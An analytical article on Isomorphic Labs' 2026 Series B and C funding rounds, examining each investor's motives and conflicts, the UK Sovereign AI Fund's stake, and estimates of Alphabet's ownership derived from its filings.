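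The growth team works with more companies than Greenoaks does. George and Raghuram wrote that it had helped more than 100 in just over seven years. A large staff also advises those companies, and the post describes help with sales, marketing, pricing and executive recruitment. Isomorphic might use the recruiters as it hires for clinical trials, but it needs little advice on sales teams because its customers are a handful of drug companies.

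Andreessen Horowitz had a very good year in AI before it invested. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* reported that two sales, of the coding tool Cursor to SpaceX and of the model marketplace OpenRouter to Stripe, were together worth more than $8 billion to the firm. Both companies were young, and drug development rarely produces gains that quickly unless the developer is sold or goes public well before its drugs are approved. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia often invest in the same AI companies. In early 2026, for example, Andreessen Horowitz co-led a $150 million round for Inferact, whose software runs AI models efficiently, and Garfinkle (2026) listed Sequoia among the other investors.

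Andreessen Horowitz also invests money for Eli Lilly, which is a customer of Isomorphic and one of its main partners. In January 2025 the two firms set up the Biotech Ecosystem Venture Fund, to which Lilly committed up to $500 million. Andreessen Horowitz's Bio + Health team manages the fund and uses it to back new medicines and technologies. There is no sign that the fund took part in the Series C, so this arrangement does not make Lilly an indirect shareholder in Isomorphic. But Lilly has been Isomorphic's partner since 2024 and may have told Andreessen Horowitz how well the collaboration was going, though neither firm has said so.

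### A platform, a team or AI itself

Investors could have bought shares in Isomorphic because they liked its platform, trusted its leaders, or expected AI to transform medicine and wanted a stake in the best-known company trying to do it. Press statements are a poor guide to how much each reason counted, because the company publishes them to make itself look good. The investors' internal analysis, which would cover the price and the risks, is private.

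The new investors were probably paying mainly for drugs that Isomorphic has not started work on, rather than for its existing programmes. At the reported valuation of $50 billion, the company was worth $45 billion without its new cash. Spread over 20 programmes, that is $2.25 billion each. If a drug that has not yet entered trials has a 5% chance of approval, each one would have to be worth $45 billion on approval to justify the price, before counting the cost of the trials and the years of waiting. Very few drugs are worth that much. Isomorphic has more than 20 programmes, which lowers the figure somewhat, but not enough to change the conclusion.

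Buhler's statement fits that reasoning best, because a platform can keep producing new programmes. The platform thesis is also attractive because a company with many programmes can survive several failures, while an ordinary biotech company can lose most of its value when one drug fails. That protection is weaker if the failures have a common cause, such as models that consistently overestimate how well molecules will work in people.

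Greenoaks seems more likely to have invested because of the team, judging by its history and its reported investment in Safe Superintelligence. Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in that laboratory, in its first $1 billion round in September 2024. If the reports about Greenoaks are right, all three new investors have already backed a company on the strength of a celebrated AI researcher and a very long-term plan. Isomorphic gives investors more to examine, including paying partners and preclinical results.

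Andreessen Horowitz's published thesis is the most general of the three and the hardest to connect to Isomorphic. People who expect AI to change medicine still disagree about how fast. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article in December 2026, contrasted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with Chris Boshoff of Pfizer. Amodei promises AI-driven cures within a decade, while Boshoff describes AI spreading quietly through drug development. Isomorphic could still benefit if Boshoff is right, but established drug companies might keep most of the gains.

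Rapid progress in AI could hurt Isomorphic, whose advantage lies in its specialised models and private data. If general-purpose models became good enough at designing molecules, drug companies could pay to use those instead. An investor that is optimistic about AI in general would do better to own shares in both Isomorphic and developers of general-purpose models, as Greenoaks, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz do.

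### The investors without names, and the absent specialists

Nobody has publicly identified the "several other new investors" in the round. The announcement on the company's website (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) uses the same phrase as the press release and adds no names. *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C Co-Led by Greenoaks* (2026), published the next day by the trade site HedgeCo.Net, doesn't name them either.

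Stripes, a New York growth investor, is the one firm known to have been interested. It built a web page, *Reimagining Drug Discovery with AI*, to court Isomorphic. On the page, Stripes introduces itself, presents its earlier investments and writes, "We believe Isomorphic Labs will revolutionize drug discovery." The page is a sales pitch and isn't evidence that Stripes got any shares, but it gives some support to Isomorphic's claim that more investors wanted to buy than it could accommodate.

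None of the named newcomers is a drug company or a specialist biotech fund. Lilly, Novartis, Johnson & Johnson and MSD all work with Isomorphic, but none is listed as an investor. They can get access to Isomorphic's technology through contracts without owning a stake in the company. A contract may suit them better, since they pay most of the money only if the research succeeds.

The absence of specialist funds is more interesting. These funds employ people with doctorates and drug-development experience to judge whether a target is sound and whether a trial is likely to succeed. They usually value a company by multiplying what each of its drugs might earn by that drug's chance of approval, then subtracting the costs. Isomorphic would look extremely expensive by that method, as the $45 billion example suggests.

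Ben Zercher, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, described this divide to BioSpace after the May round. Zercher said investors had spent the previous two years pushing AI drug companies away from "platform promises" and towards specific drugs in clinical development. Isomorphic had escaped that pressure, Zercher said, because of Alphabet's support and its "DeepMind halo". Zercher thought it was probably healthy for such large rounds to give technology investors somewhere to put their money while other biotech companies kept working to get drugs to patients.

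HedgeCo.Net similarly wrote of the Series C that growth investors and crossover investors, which buy both private and listed shares, were backing AI companies that had not yet reached clinical trials. Citing Quartz, it reported that drug-discovery start-ups had raised a record $23.2 billion in 2026. If that total includes both of Isomorphic's rounds this year, the company raised about 31% of it, so a few technology investors can make the whole field look popular.

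Some specialist biotech funds may be among the unnamed investors. Others may not have been invited, or may be too small, since even a $100 million investment, a major commitment for many biotech funds, would have bought only a very small stake in the company. The lack of a named specialist therefore doesn't show that specialists examined Isomorphic and turned it down. Andreessen Horowitz also has its own biotechnology team to consult. Still, a well-known specialist fund would have been a useful endorsement, and a company that had one would normally want to mention it.

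### Shares in competing companies

All three firms hold stakes in companies that compete, or might compete, with Isomorphic. The closest rivals are other companies that use AI to design drugs.

Sequoia was an early investor in Xaira Therapeutics, one of the largest AI drug discovery companies, which launched in San Francisco in April 2024 with more than $1 billion. Like Isomorphic, Xaira combines its own AI models with its own drug programmes. It grew partly out of the laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis and John Jumper. Xaira first focused on designing proteins such as antibodies, while Isomorphic started with small molecules, but Isomorphic's plan to expand into biologics will bring the two companies into more direct competition.

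Andreessen Horowitz has backed Genesis Therapeutics, now called Genesis Molecular AI, and co-led its $200 million round in 2023. Genesis designs small molecules, and in October 2025 it released Pearl, a model that predicts how a molecule binds to a protein. Genesis reported better results with Pearl than with AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic later reported a large improvement on the same problem with its own engine, so Andreessen Horowitz now has shares in two companies competing to solve it.

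Greenoaks has no known stake in another AI drug designer, but it has invested in Anthropic, which sells a version of Claude for life-science research. Sequoia has also invested in Anthropic, and both Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz own shares in OpenAI. OpenAI has developed a model for redesigning proteins with the longevity company Retro Biosciences. It was also an early investor in Chai Discovery, which designs antibodies with AI, so Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz have a small indirect interest in Chai. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell tools to researchers and do not run large drug programmes of their own.

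Venture firms once tried hard to avoid investing in companies that competed with each other. In 2020 Sequoia gave up its shares in Finix, a payments start-up in which it had just invested $21 million, because it decided that Finix competed with Stripe, an older investment. It let Finix keep the money. The custom has weakened in AI, where a few companies need enormous sums and the largest investors want a stake in several. When OpenAI raised money in October 2024, it reportedly asked its investors not to fund five rivals, including Safe Superintelligence, in which Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz had invested the month before.

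The immediate risk for Isomorphic is that confidential information could reach a competitor. Investors commonly receive financial reports and sometimes learn about research plans. They do not need to see molecular structures or a partner's list of targets, and a company can withhold sensitive material from investors with shares in a rival. Withholding it would be harder if the investor had a board seat, because directors see more. Directors must also avoid conflicts of interest under British law, so a Sequoia partner on the boards of both Isomorphic and Xaira would be in a difficult position.

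Investors' loyalty could become a problem if Isomorphic needs more money after a failed trial. A firm with no other investment in the field would have a strong reason to keep supporting it, while one that also had shares in Xaira or Genesis could invest there instead. Greenoaks has the fewest such alternatives, and its habit of making large bets suggests that it would have the most to lose. But investors with several companies in the field may understand the science better and be less alarmed by a single failure.

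## The returning outside investors: Thrive Capital, MGX, Temasek and the UK government's fund

Four of the outside investors in the Series C had invested in Isomorphic before: Thrive Capital, the New York venture firm that led the first two rounds, and the three state-backed funds that joined in May 2026. As shareholders, they had probably seen more of the company's finances and research than new investors had, so their decision to invest again could be good evidence about the company. But that depends on how much each of them bought, which neither they nor Isomorphic has disclosed.

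### Thrive Capital

Thrive puts most of its money into a few companies. In August 2026 its founder, Joshua Kushner, sent investors the firm's first formal letter, which Bloomberg obtained. Thrive manages $60 billion, and Bloomberg estimated that about 90% of each fund goes into its 15 largest investments, according to InternetUA's *Засновник Thrive Capital застеріг венчурних інвесторів від ейфорії навколо ШІ* (2026), which relayed the coverage. Kushner contrasted this with the common Silicon Valley practice of making many bets and hoping that a few big successes will pay for the rest.

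When Thrive led the Series B, Kushner cited the team and the company's progress in building a single drug design engine in Isomorphic Labs' release. He did not mention any particular drug. Of the team, he said, "Over the past year, our conviction in the team has only deepened." The word "deepened" suggests that the team was already a large part of the case for investing in March 2025, when Isomorphic had published much less about its technology.

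Thrive is best known for backing OpenAI, one of Google's main rivals in AI. It led OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024, and Bloomberg pointed out the rivalry when Thrive led Isomorphic's first outside round five months later. Since December 2025, OpenAI has also owned part of Thrive Holdings, a separate Thrive business that buys companies and introduces AI into them. Alphabet therefore let a competitor's close ally lead the Isomorphic round, which is less surprising given that Isomorphic does not sell chatbots and its shareholders get no stake in DeepMind.

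Thrive has a more direct conflict in drug discovery. Like OpenAI, it was an early investor in the antibody design company Chai Discovery, which would become a competitor if Isomorphic moved into biologics as planned.

### Why Thrive might have stopped leading

Greenoaks and Sequoia took over as leads in November. A change of lead has two common interpretations, one more favorable to the company than the other.

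On a favorable reading, an investor with no earlier investment to protect has now set the company's price. An existing shareholder that leads a round wants a low price as a buyer, but a high price raises the reported value of the shares it already has.

Suppose an investor owns 5% of a company that is raising $5 billion, and buys 5% of the new shares for $250 million. It pays the same amount and still owns 5% whether the company is valued at $40 billion or $50 billion, but the higher valuation lets it report a larger gain to its own backers. A newcomer that spends $250 million gets 0.625% of the company at $40 billion and only 0.5% at $50 billion, so it has a reason to argue for the lower valuation.

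This problem affects only the Series B among Isomorphic's three rounds. Thrive was a newcomer when it led the 2025 round. By the Series B in May 2026 it was an existing shareholder, and newcomers such as MGX and Temasek could normally only accept its price or stay out. Two firms that were not among the company's named shareholders set the November price, so it is better evidence of what an outsider would pay, although outsiders can overpay too.

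Thrive may instead have already held as much of Isomorphic as it wanted. If 15 investments take up 90% of a fund, they average 6% each, and a $1 billion position of that weight would need a fund of nearly $17 billion. Thrive can exceed the average for a favourite company and spread a holding over several funds, but it still has limits. Its Isomorphic shares may also have risen to between two and five times their May price, if the reported $50 billion valuation is right, so the holding could have outgrown its intended size without Thrive buying more.

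Thrive's other actions in 2026 are consistent with such a limit. *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that one of Thrive's funds had grown to about $3.7 billion because of OpenAI and SpaceX, and that the firm was selling part of its OpenAI stake. Kushner's letter said Thrive had returned more than $1 billion to its investors over the previous twelve months, a small amount next to the $60 billion it manages. A firm whose gains are mostly unrealized has a reason to sell some shares and be careful about buying more.

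Price may have mattered as well. Kushner warned in the letter that an exceptional company is not a good investment at every price, according to InternetUA. Thrive could think highly of Isomorphic and still not want to invest a very large sum at a $50 billion valuation. But the warning was general, and the letter came out three months before the Series C. Thrive may also have offered to lead and lost to a better offer, or Isomorphic may have wanted new lead investors to bring in new money.

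The size of Thrive's November investment would help distinguish these explanations. If Thrive bought enough shares to keep its percentage, or asked for more than it was allotted, it had probably not reached its limit. A very small purchase would suggest that it had, or that it disliked the price. Knowing whether Thrive made its own offer, and at what valuation, would also help.

Some of this could become public. A private British company has to report changes in its shareholders each year in a confirmation statement. The statement due in early 2027 should show how many shares Thrive has, unless the investors hold their shares through a foreign holding company.

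### MGX

Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, founded MGX in 2024 to invest in artificial intelligence. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs the company. MGX invests in data centres, chips, and AI models and their uses, and has named life sciences as one of those uses.

MGX has invested in several leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Aroko, a newsletter, also lists a 15% stake in TikTok's American business and a part in the purchase of Aligned Data Centers for more than $40 billion. With Isomorphic, MGX added an Alphabet company to its holdings in three of Google's competitors. It seems to be trying to own part of all the leading AI developers rather than judging which one will win.

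There may also be a medical motive. G42 and Mubadala set up M42, a large healthcare group that runs hospitals and a national genome-sequencing programme. Its patients and genetic data would make it an obvious candidate for Isomorphic's planned network of research partners. This is only a guess, since neither side has announced such a partnership.

### Temasek

Temasek is much older than MGX and invests in a much wider range of industries. Singapore's government founded it in 1974 and still owns all of it, through the Minister for Finance. In March 2025 its portfolio was worth S$434 billion, about US$324 billion, and included banks, airlines, telecoms and property. It invests its own money and has no ten-year fund to wind up, so waiting for a drug to get through trials is easier for it than for most venture firms.

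Isomorphic fits two of the long-term trends that guide Temasek's investments, the spread of digital technology and longer lifespans. In 2020 Temasek bought into BioNTech, the German company that developed a Covid-19 vaccine with Pfizer, and it controls Manipal, a large Indian hospital chain. It has also invested in the AI company Anthropic, and it joined MGX, BlackRock and Microsoft in a partnership that finances data centres before it and MGX bought shares in Isomorphic.

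Isomorphic's releases include no statement from MGX or Temasek, although the May release quotes executives from Alphabet, Thrive and GV. The motives suggested here are therefore inferred from what the two funds usually buy. Bloomberg said the May round had "new support from sovereign wealth funds", a description that fits MGX and Temasek but fits the far smaller British fund less well.

### The UK Sovereign AI Fund

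The British government launched the Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 with £500 million. It is a venture capital fund that buys shares in British AI companies for both commercial and political reasons. Answering a parliamentary question in March, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said it would invest in "strategically significant" companies and anchor them in the country (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The fund's strategy, *From investment to sovereignty* (Sovereign AI, 2026), says British companies have too often had to raise money abroad.

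The fund announced its investment in Isomorphic on 12 May, the day of the Series B, but did not give the amount. The government's press release, *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* (2026), says that specific figures are commercially sensitive and that typical investments are around £1 million to £10 million, though each company's circumstances differ. Sovereign AI's home page, *Backing British AI Startups*, gives the same range, but its search-engine summary gives £1 million to £20 million.

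If Isomorphic got a typical cheque of £10 million, the government owns very little of the company. European Biotechnology's *Isomorphic megadeal lifts UK biotech funding to five-year high* puts the Series B at £1.55 billion, so £10 million would have been about 0.6% of the round. If the round bought 15% of the company, £10 million bought about 0.1%. At November's reported valuation of $50 billion, another £10 million would buy less than 0.03%, and even the fund's entire £500 million would buy only about 1.4%.

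Sovereign AI (2026) said that, besides investing, it would give Isomorphic access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas. Under the fund's general terms, a company can get up to one million hours of computing on AI chips and ten fast-tracked visas for research staff, each granted within one working day. At an assumed commercial price of $3 an hour, the computing would be worth up to $3 million. That is a small sum for Isomorphic, which has raised $7.7 billion, though it could transform a start-up with eight employees. The visas might be more useful, since a delay in hiring one important scientist can hold up a project even at a well-funded company.

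Ministers don't normally choose the investments. Narayan said in May that an independent investment committee makes the vast majority of decisions, while the board of British Technology Investments, a government-owned company, can decide exceptional cases (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). Narayan gave this answer ten days after the Isomorphic announcement and did not specify who had approved that investment.

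### The argument over public money

Isomorphic is an unusual choice for the UK government's fund. According to its strategy, the fund usually invests early, when its support can make the most difference. Isomorphic is part of one of the world's richest companies and was raising $2.1 billion at the time. The Stack drew this contrast in its headline, *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab*.

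The objection is partly about waste. The £1.55 billion round would surely have gone ahead without the government's £10 million, which could have mattered a great deal to a smaller company. Eight British biotech companies raised an average of £6.4 million each in seed funding, usually a start-up's first significant investment, in the second quarter of 2026, according to European Biotechnology. The government's £10 million would have paid for about one and a half such rounds. The fund also invests in small companies. In November it gave money and computing to Potential Sciences, another British start-up that uses AI to design medicines (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026).

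Critics also doubt that the fund can keep companies in Britain. The campaign group The New Contract learned through freedom of information requests that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were American-owned, and that the government had attached no conditions to the investments. Darling reported these findings in *Who owns the future?*, a New Statesman article, and concluded that the state was "helpless" to stop a company from moving abroad or selling itself to a technology giant. The article does not mention Isomorphic, which already belongs to a technology giant.

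British ministers can block a takeover on national security grounds whether or not the state owns shares. That power would not stop Isomorphic from gradually moving research jobs to its offices in Massachusetts or Switzerland, and neither would a 0.1% stake, unless it came with a negotiated special right. Aroko writes of governments that invest in AI that "a sovereign check buys a share of the returns." Control over the technology usually depends on other arrangements.

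Ownership matters most in a crisis. In *The Two Empires of AI*, Tugendhat warned that American export controls could reach technology developed in London. He wrote, "The building is in King’s Cross. The sovereignty is in Mountain View," referring to the California city where Google has its headquarters. The warning is plausible because in June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its most advanced models. Isomorphic's drug design engine is a different kind of product, and so far there is no sign that the US government wants to restrict it.

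The government has justified the investment mainly by the company's importance. Liz Kendall, then science and technology secretary, said that Isomorphic's work could cut years off the development of medicines. Joséphine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, called it "one of the most consequential companies being built anywhere in the world" and stressed that it was being built in Britain. Health is also one of the fund's five priority areas. In a House of Lords debate on 1 June, a minister gave the broader aim of ensuring that Britain "has a stake in a world economy transformed by AI" (Westminster Brief, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026).

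In the same debate, one peer said that Britain tends to lose its AI companies to foreign investors when they start to grow, and that this is a bigger problem than initial funding. That is a better argument for backing a company as large as Isomorphic, since a fund that backed only tiny start-ups would not address the problem. But the argument applies poorly to Isomorphic itself, because Alphabet owned it from the start and £10 million is far too little to replace foreign money in a round of this size.

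The investment may still make a profit for taxpayers. If the fund put in £10 million in May, those shares would be worth between £21 million and £54 million on paper at a $50 billion valuation, assuming the Series B sold between 10% and 25% of the company. A profit would answer the charge of waste fairly well, but it would not show that the investment had kept anything in Britain. Narayan said the fund's success would be judged partly on whether it anchors companies in the country and draws in private capital, and it will be hard to show that it did either for Isomorphic.

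James Wise, the venture capitalist who chairs the fund, has defended it against criticism that Sifted called a backlash (*James Wise on why the Sovereign AI Unit criticism is wrong*).

### What it means that everyone came back

Isomorphic Labs said that "all existing investors" returned, but this doesn't show how confident each one was, because an investor counts as taking part however little it invests.

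The table shows what a hypothetical investor that owned 2% of Isomorphic before the Series C would own afterwards if Isomorphic sold a 10% stake in the round at a $50 billion post-money valuation.

| Cheque in the Series C | Stake afterwards | Counts as taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80% | No |
| $5 million | 1.81% | Yes |
| $50 million | 1.90% | Yes |
| $100 million | 2.00% | Yes |

If the investor put in $5 million, it would end up in almost the same position as if it had invested nothing, but the company could still list it as an investor. If the British fund kept to its usual range, it could be listed for investing as little as £1 million.

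A small investment would not necessarily show a lack of enthusiasm either, because the round was oversubscribed and Isomorphic may have given some investors fewer shares than they wanted.

Returning investors also have reasons to buy that have little to do with new evidence. They want the round to succeed because it supports the value of the shares they already own and gives the company money to keep going. They also know that people would notice if they stayed out. MGX, Temasek and the British fund had first invested only six months earlier. Unless something had gone badly wrong, changing their minds would have been awkward, and no drug had yet entered a trial that could have given them a reason to.

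A refusal to invest would have been more informative than a small purchase, particularly if it came from Thrive. Thrive has been an outside shareholder for longer than any of these investors except GV, which is funded by Alphabet, and it can afford to buy more. If it had declined to buy even a few shares, Greenoaks and Sequoia would have wanted to know what it had learned since May. The reason might have been innocent, such as a fund with no money left or a dislike of the price, but suspicion alone can frighten off other buyers or push the price down. A refusal by the British fund would have meant much less, because it could have said that a $5 billion round was unsuitable for a £500 million fund meant for start-ups.

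On 31 October, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had lowered its target by $10 billion after some investors cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI companies. Isomorphic closed its round less than three weeks later without losing any of its named backers. That makes their return a little more impressive than it would be in a calmer market, although any of them could have reduced their commitments without the announcement showing it.

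## Alphabet's money and its likely stake

Alphabet invests in Isomorphic directly and through two investment firms, GV and CapitalG. It supplies all the capital both firms invest, so an estimate of its stake has to include their holdings.

| Route | Source of the capital | Who decides | Usual investments | Isomorphic rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, the parent | Alphabet | Alphabet's management | Its own businesses, among others | All three, and sole funder before 2025 |
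| GV | Alphabet | GV's partners | Companies at every stage | All three |
| CapitalG | Alphabet | CapitalG's partners | Companies ready to grow | May and November 2026 |

### The parent company

Alphabet was Isomorphic's only shareholder until March 2025, and the company's losses were small at first. Isomorphic lost £17 million in 2022 and £60 million in 2023, according to Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024). Its staff grew from 43 to 71 between those years. The share issues of 2021 and 2024 raised £271 million in total, and the company has since raised more than twenty times that amount.

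BioPharma Dive described the 2024 share issue as a sale to Alphabet. The direct buyer was Isomorphic's immediate holding company, which Sifted called a US-based entity owned by Alphabet. If the outside investors bought shares in that holding company, the price they paid may never appear in the UK company register.

Alphabet's management decides how much the parent invests in Isomorphic. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, spoke for Alphabet when the Series B closed in May. Alphabet is not an independent judge of Isomorphic, because it created the company and Hassabis, who runs Isomorphic, is also Alphabet's chief scientist.

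### GV

GV started in 2009 as Google Ventures, with $60 million. GV says it now manages more than $10 billion and has 400 active investments. Alphabet is its only limited partner, which means Alphabet supplies the money and bears nearly all the gains and losses, while GV's general partners choose the investments.

GV says it has the autonomy of a traditional venture firm, including the freedom to back Google's direct competitors. Its record supports that claim. It invested in the taxi company Uber in 2013, and Alphabet's driverless-car business, Waymo, sued Uber over trade secrets in 2017.

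GV's independence is harder to judge with Isomorphic because GV was investing Alphabet's money in a company Alphabet already owned, so turning it down would have been awkward. GV may still have assessed Isomorphic as strictly as any other company, and there is no evidence that Alphabet pressed it to invest.

Krishna Yeshwant, the GV managing partner who has spoken for the investment, explained it in an interview for *Demis Hassabis on Isomorphic’s $600 million raise, AI, and healthcare’s future* (Garfinkle, 2025). He said machine learning could help with "figuring out biology, figuring out targets" as well as with designing drugs. If so, Isomorphic could also reduce the failures caused by choosing the wrong target. By May 2026 Yeshwant was emphasizing the team more, and Isomorphic Labs quoted him calling it "unmatched".

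### CapitalG

CapitalG is Alphabet's growth fund, which usually invests at a later stage than GV. Laela Sturdy became its managing partner in 2023, when it managed more than $4 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Like GV, it has Alphabet as its only limited partner and calls itself independent.

CapitalG first invested in Isomorphic in May 2026, fourteen months after GV. The delay fits its focus on later-stage companies, but Isomorphic is still an odd choice. CapitalG's *G is for Google and Growth* describes the companies it invests in as having "achieved product-market fit", meaning that customers clearly want what they sell. Isomorphic has no medicine on sale, although several large drug companies pay for its research.

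CapitalG attracts founders partly by offering access to Google, including "technical depth from DeepMind", but that access is worth little to Isomorphic, which grew out of DeepMind.

Outsiders have questioned CapitalG's independence before. In 2019 David Lawee, who then led CapitalG, sat on the board of the ride-hailing company Lyft while Congress was investigating Google's market power. Michael Kades, a competition specialist at a progressive think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that the seat could make Google appear to influence Lyft even if CapitalG was formally separate. CapitalG's independence matters little at Isomorphic, because Alphabet already has plenty of influence there.

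GV and CapitalG probably supplied much less than Alphabet itself. GV's $10 billion is spread over 400 companies, an average of $25 million each. CapitalG makes fewer, larger investments, but even one of $400 million would have been up to a tenth of the money it managed in 2023.

### How much of the $7.7 billion came from Alphabet

The $7.7 billion Isomorphic has raised includes money from the Alphabet group, which has invested in every round, although Bloomberg called the Series B the company's "second round of outside capital".

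Neither Isomorphic Labs nor Alphabet has published the split between Alphabet's money and other investors'. For the 2025 round, Isomorphic mentioned only "follow-on capital" from Alphabet. 董, relaying Bloomberg's reporting in Chinese, wrote that Alphabet had supplied "a large part" (很大一部分) of the May 2026 round, though Bloomberg's English wording may have been slightly stronger or weaker. Hassabis declined at the time to give the size of Alphabet's stake. For the November round, Isomorphic referred to "continued significant investment from Alphabet".

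Alphabet's accounts offer a better clue, because they report the cash that outsiders pay for new shares in companies Alphabet controls, as "sale of interest in consolidated entities". This figure excludes purchases by Alphabet itself, and presumably those by GV and CapitalG, because transactions within a group cancel out in its accounts.

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists $400 million of these sales for the first half of 2025. All of them came in the first quarter, which ended on the day Isomorphic announced its $600 million round. The sales were $558 million in the second quarter of 2026, when Isomorphic announced the Series B.

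| Round | Total raised | Most that outsiders could have paid | Least that the Alphabet group could have paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $600 million | $400 million | $200 million (33.3%) |
| May 2026 | $2.1 billion | $558 million | $1.54 billion (73.4%) |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | Not yet known | Not yet known |

These limits hold only if the investors paid in the periods covered, and some may have paid in instalments. Isomorphic's British company issued more shares in August 2025, which might reflect a second payment for the first round. Some of the May money could also have arrived before April or after June. Alphabet reported another $3.2 billion of such sales in the first quarter of 2026, although a large funding round at Waymo that February probably explains most of it.

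The figures also cover every company Alphabet controls. If another subsidiary sold shares in the same quarter, outsiders put less money into Isomorphic than the maximum implied by the table.

Still, the result for May fits the report that Alphabet supplied a large part of the money. It would mean that Thrive, which led the $2.1 billion round, put in at most $558 million together with MGX, Temasek and the British fund. Hassabis called the round "a massive vote of confidence from a diverse group of top-tier international investors", but if the limit is right, nearly three-quarters of the money came from Alphabet's side.

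On the same assumption, the Alphabet group paid at least $1.74 billion of the $2.7 billion raised in the first two rounds. Outsiders would then have supplied less than $6 billion of the $7.7 billion raised in all three rounds, even if the whole Series C is counted as theirs. Their actual contribution would be smaller, because Alphabet, GV and CapitalG also invested in the Series C. Alphabet's 2026 annual report, due early next year, should contain enough information to calculate a similar limit for the November round.

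### How a new round changes a stake

An investor's percentage stake after a round depends on its stake before the round, the share of the company sold in the round (d), and the fraction of the new money it supplies (f).

new stake = old stake × (1 − d) + f × d

The first term is what dilution leaves of the old holding, and the second is the investor's part of the new shares.

Rearranging the formula gives the change in the stake:

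change = d × (f − old stake)

An investor's stake therefore falls only if its share of the new money is smaller than its existing share of the company. Suppose the Alphabet group held 70% before November and the $5 billion bought 10% of the company, as it would at the reported $50 billion valuation.

| Alphabet group's part of the Series C | Cost | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 63% |
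| 40% | $2 billion | 67% |
| 70% | $3.5 billion | 70% |

An investment of $2 billion would count as "significant", but Alphabet's stake would still have fallen by three percentage points. A majority owner would have to supply most of the $5 billion to keep its stake from falling.

### From 100% to the present

Alphabet started with 100%, so applying the formula to each round in turn gives an estimate of its current stake. The share of the company sold in each round is an assumption.

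Alphabet's stake would be lowest if it bought nothing in any of the three rounds. If Isomorphic sold 25%, 25% and 10% of the company in those rounds, Alphabet would keep 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.9, or 50.6%. If it sold 20%, 20% and 9.1%, Alphabet would keep 58.2%. The first set of percentages implies that Isomorphic was worth $2.4 billion after the March 2025 round and $8.4 billion after the Series B, and the second implies $3 billion and $10.5 billion.

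Alphabet did buy shares in every round, so its real stake should be higher than these two figures unless the early rounds sold much more of the company. The table adds some possible purchases. The 33.3% and 73.4% come from the limits in Alphabet's accounts, and the 40% for November is only a guess.

| Alphabet group's part of each round | Stake if the rounds sold 25%, 25% and 10% | Stake if they sold 20%, 20% and 9.1% |
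|---|---|---|
| Nothing in any round | 50.6% | 58.2% |
| 33.3%, 50%, 40% | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| 33.3%, 73.4%, nothing | 72.8% | 76.4% |
| 33.3%, 73.4%, 40% | 76.8% | 80.0% |

All of these figures are illustrations, but those that include plausible purchases fall between about 70% and 80%. The second row, which assumes that outsiders paid for half of the Series B, shows that this range doesn't depend much on how Alphabet's accounts are read. The uncertainty about November also has a limited effect, because the Series C probably sold only about a tenth of the company, though it raised by far the most money. Even if Alphabet bought nothing in that round, its stake would have fallen by only about eight percentage points.

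Alphabet's stake probably fell in November. If the group owned 80.9% beforehand, as it would have under the first set of assumptions and the limits from the accounts, keeping that percentage would have cost just over $4 billion. That would have left less than $1 billion for Greenoaks, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, the unnamed newcomers and the four returning outside investors. This is possible, given how little the outsiders may have paid in May, but it would be a surprisingly small part of a round with two outside leads.

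The estimates also leave out shares for staff. Young companies often set aside 10% or more of their shares for employees, which dilutes other holders. If Isomorphic issued staff shares on top of those counted here, and they made up a tenth of the enlarged total, a 76.8% stake would fall to 69.1%, and the lowest estimate, 50.6%, would fall to 45.6%. Alphabet could still control the company with less than half of the shares if its shares carried extra votes or special rights.

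Alphabet probably owns between about two-thirds and four-fifths of Isomorphic Labs, allowing for staff awards. Its stake could be lower if the early rounds each sold much more than a quarter of the company, and higher if they each sold much less than a fifth.

### Why Alphabet might want outsiders

Alphabet could easily have paid the whole $5 billion. It reported $242 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, and it spent $80.6 billion on property and equipment in the first half of the year, or about $5 billion every eleven days.

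Sharing the cost could still be attractive to Alphabet, which needs so much capital for data centres that it raised about $106 billion from new shares and debt in the same six months. Isomorphic also belongs to Other Bets, Alphabet's group of younger businesses, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Alphabet doesn't publish Isomorphic's part of that loss. Outside money reduces the cash that Alphabet has to supply, but not the operating loss it reports while it still counts Isomorphic as part of its own business.

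Alphabet (2026) told shareholders in April that it would "continue to manage and invest in Other Bets responsibly". This is too vague to show that Alphabet has a policy of making its experimental businesses find other backers, though it would fit one. Waymo, the largest of the Other Bets, also takes outside money.

When Alphabet was the sole shareholder, it set Isomorphic's price itself. A price that Greenoaks and Sequoia agreed to pay gives Alphabet's managers an outside check on their own opinion of Isomorphic. Without that check, they might keep funding a weak project because they started it or because a famous scientist runs it. The check works better when outside investors put in a large part of the money, which they may not have done in May.

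Such a price would also help if Alphabet ever wanted to sell shares in Isomorphic or separate from it. Hassabis told Bloomberg in May that a full separation was "definitely one of the options", according to Quartz (2026).

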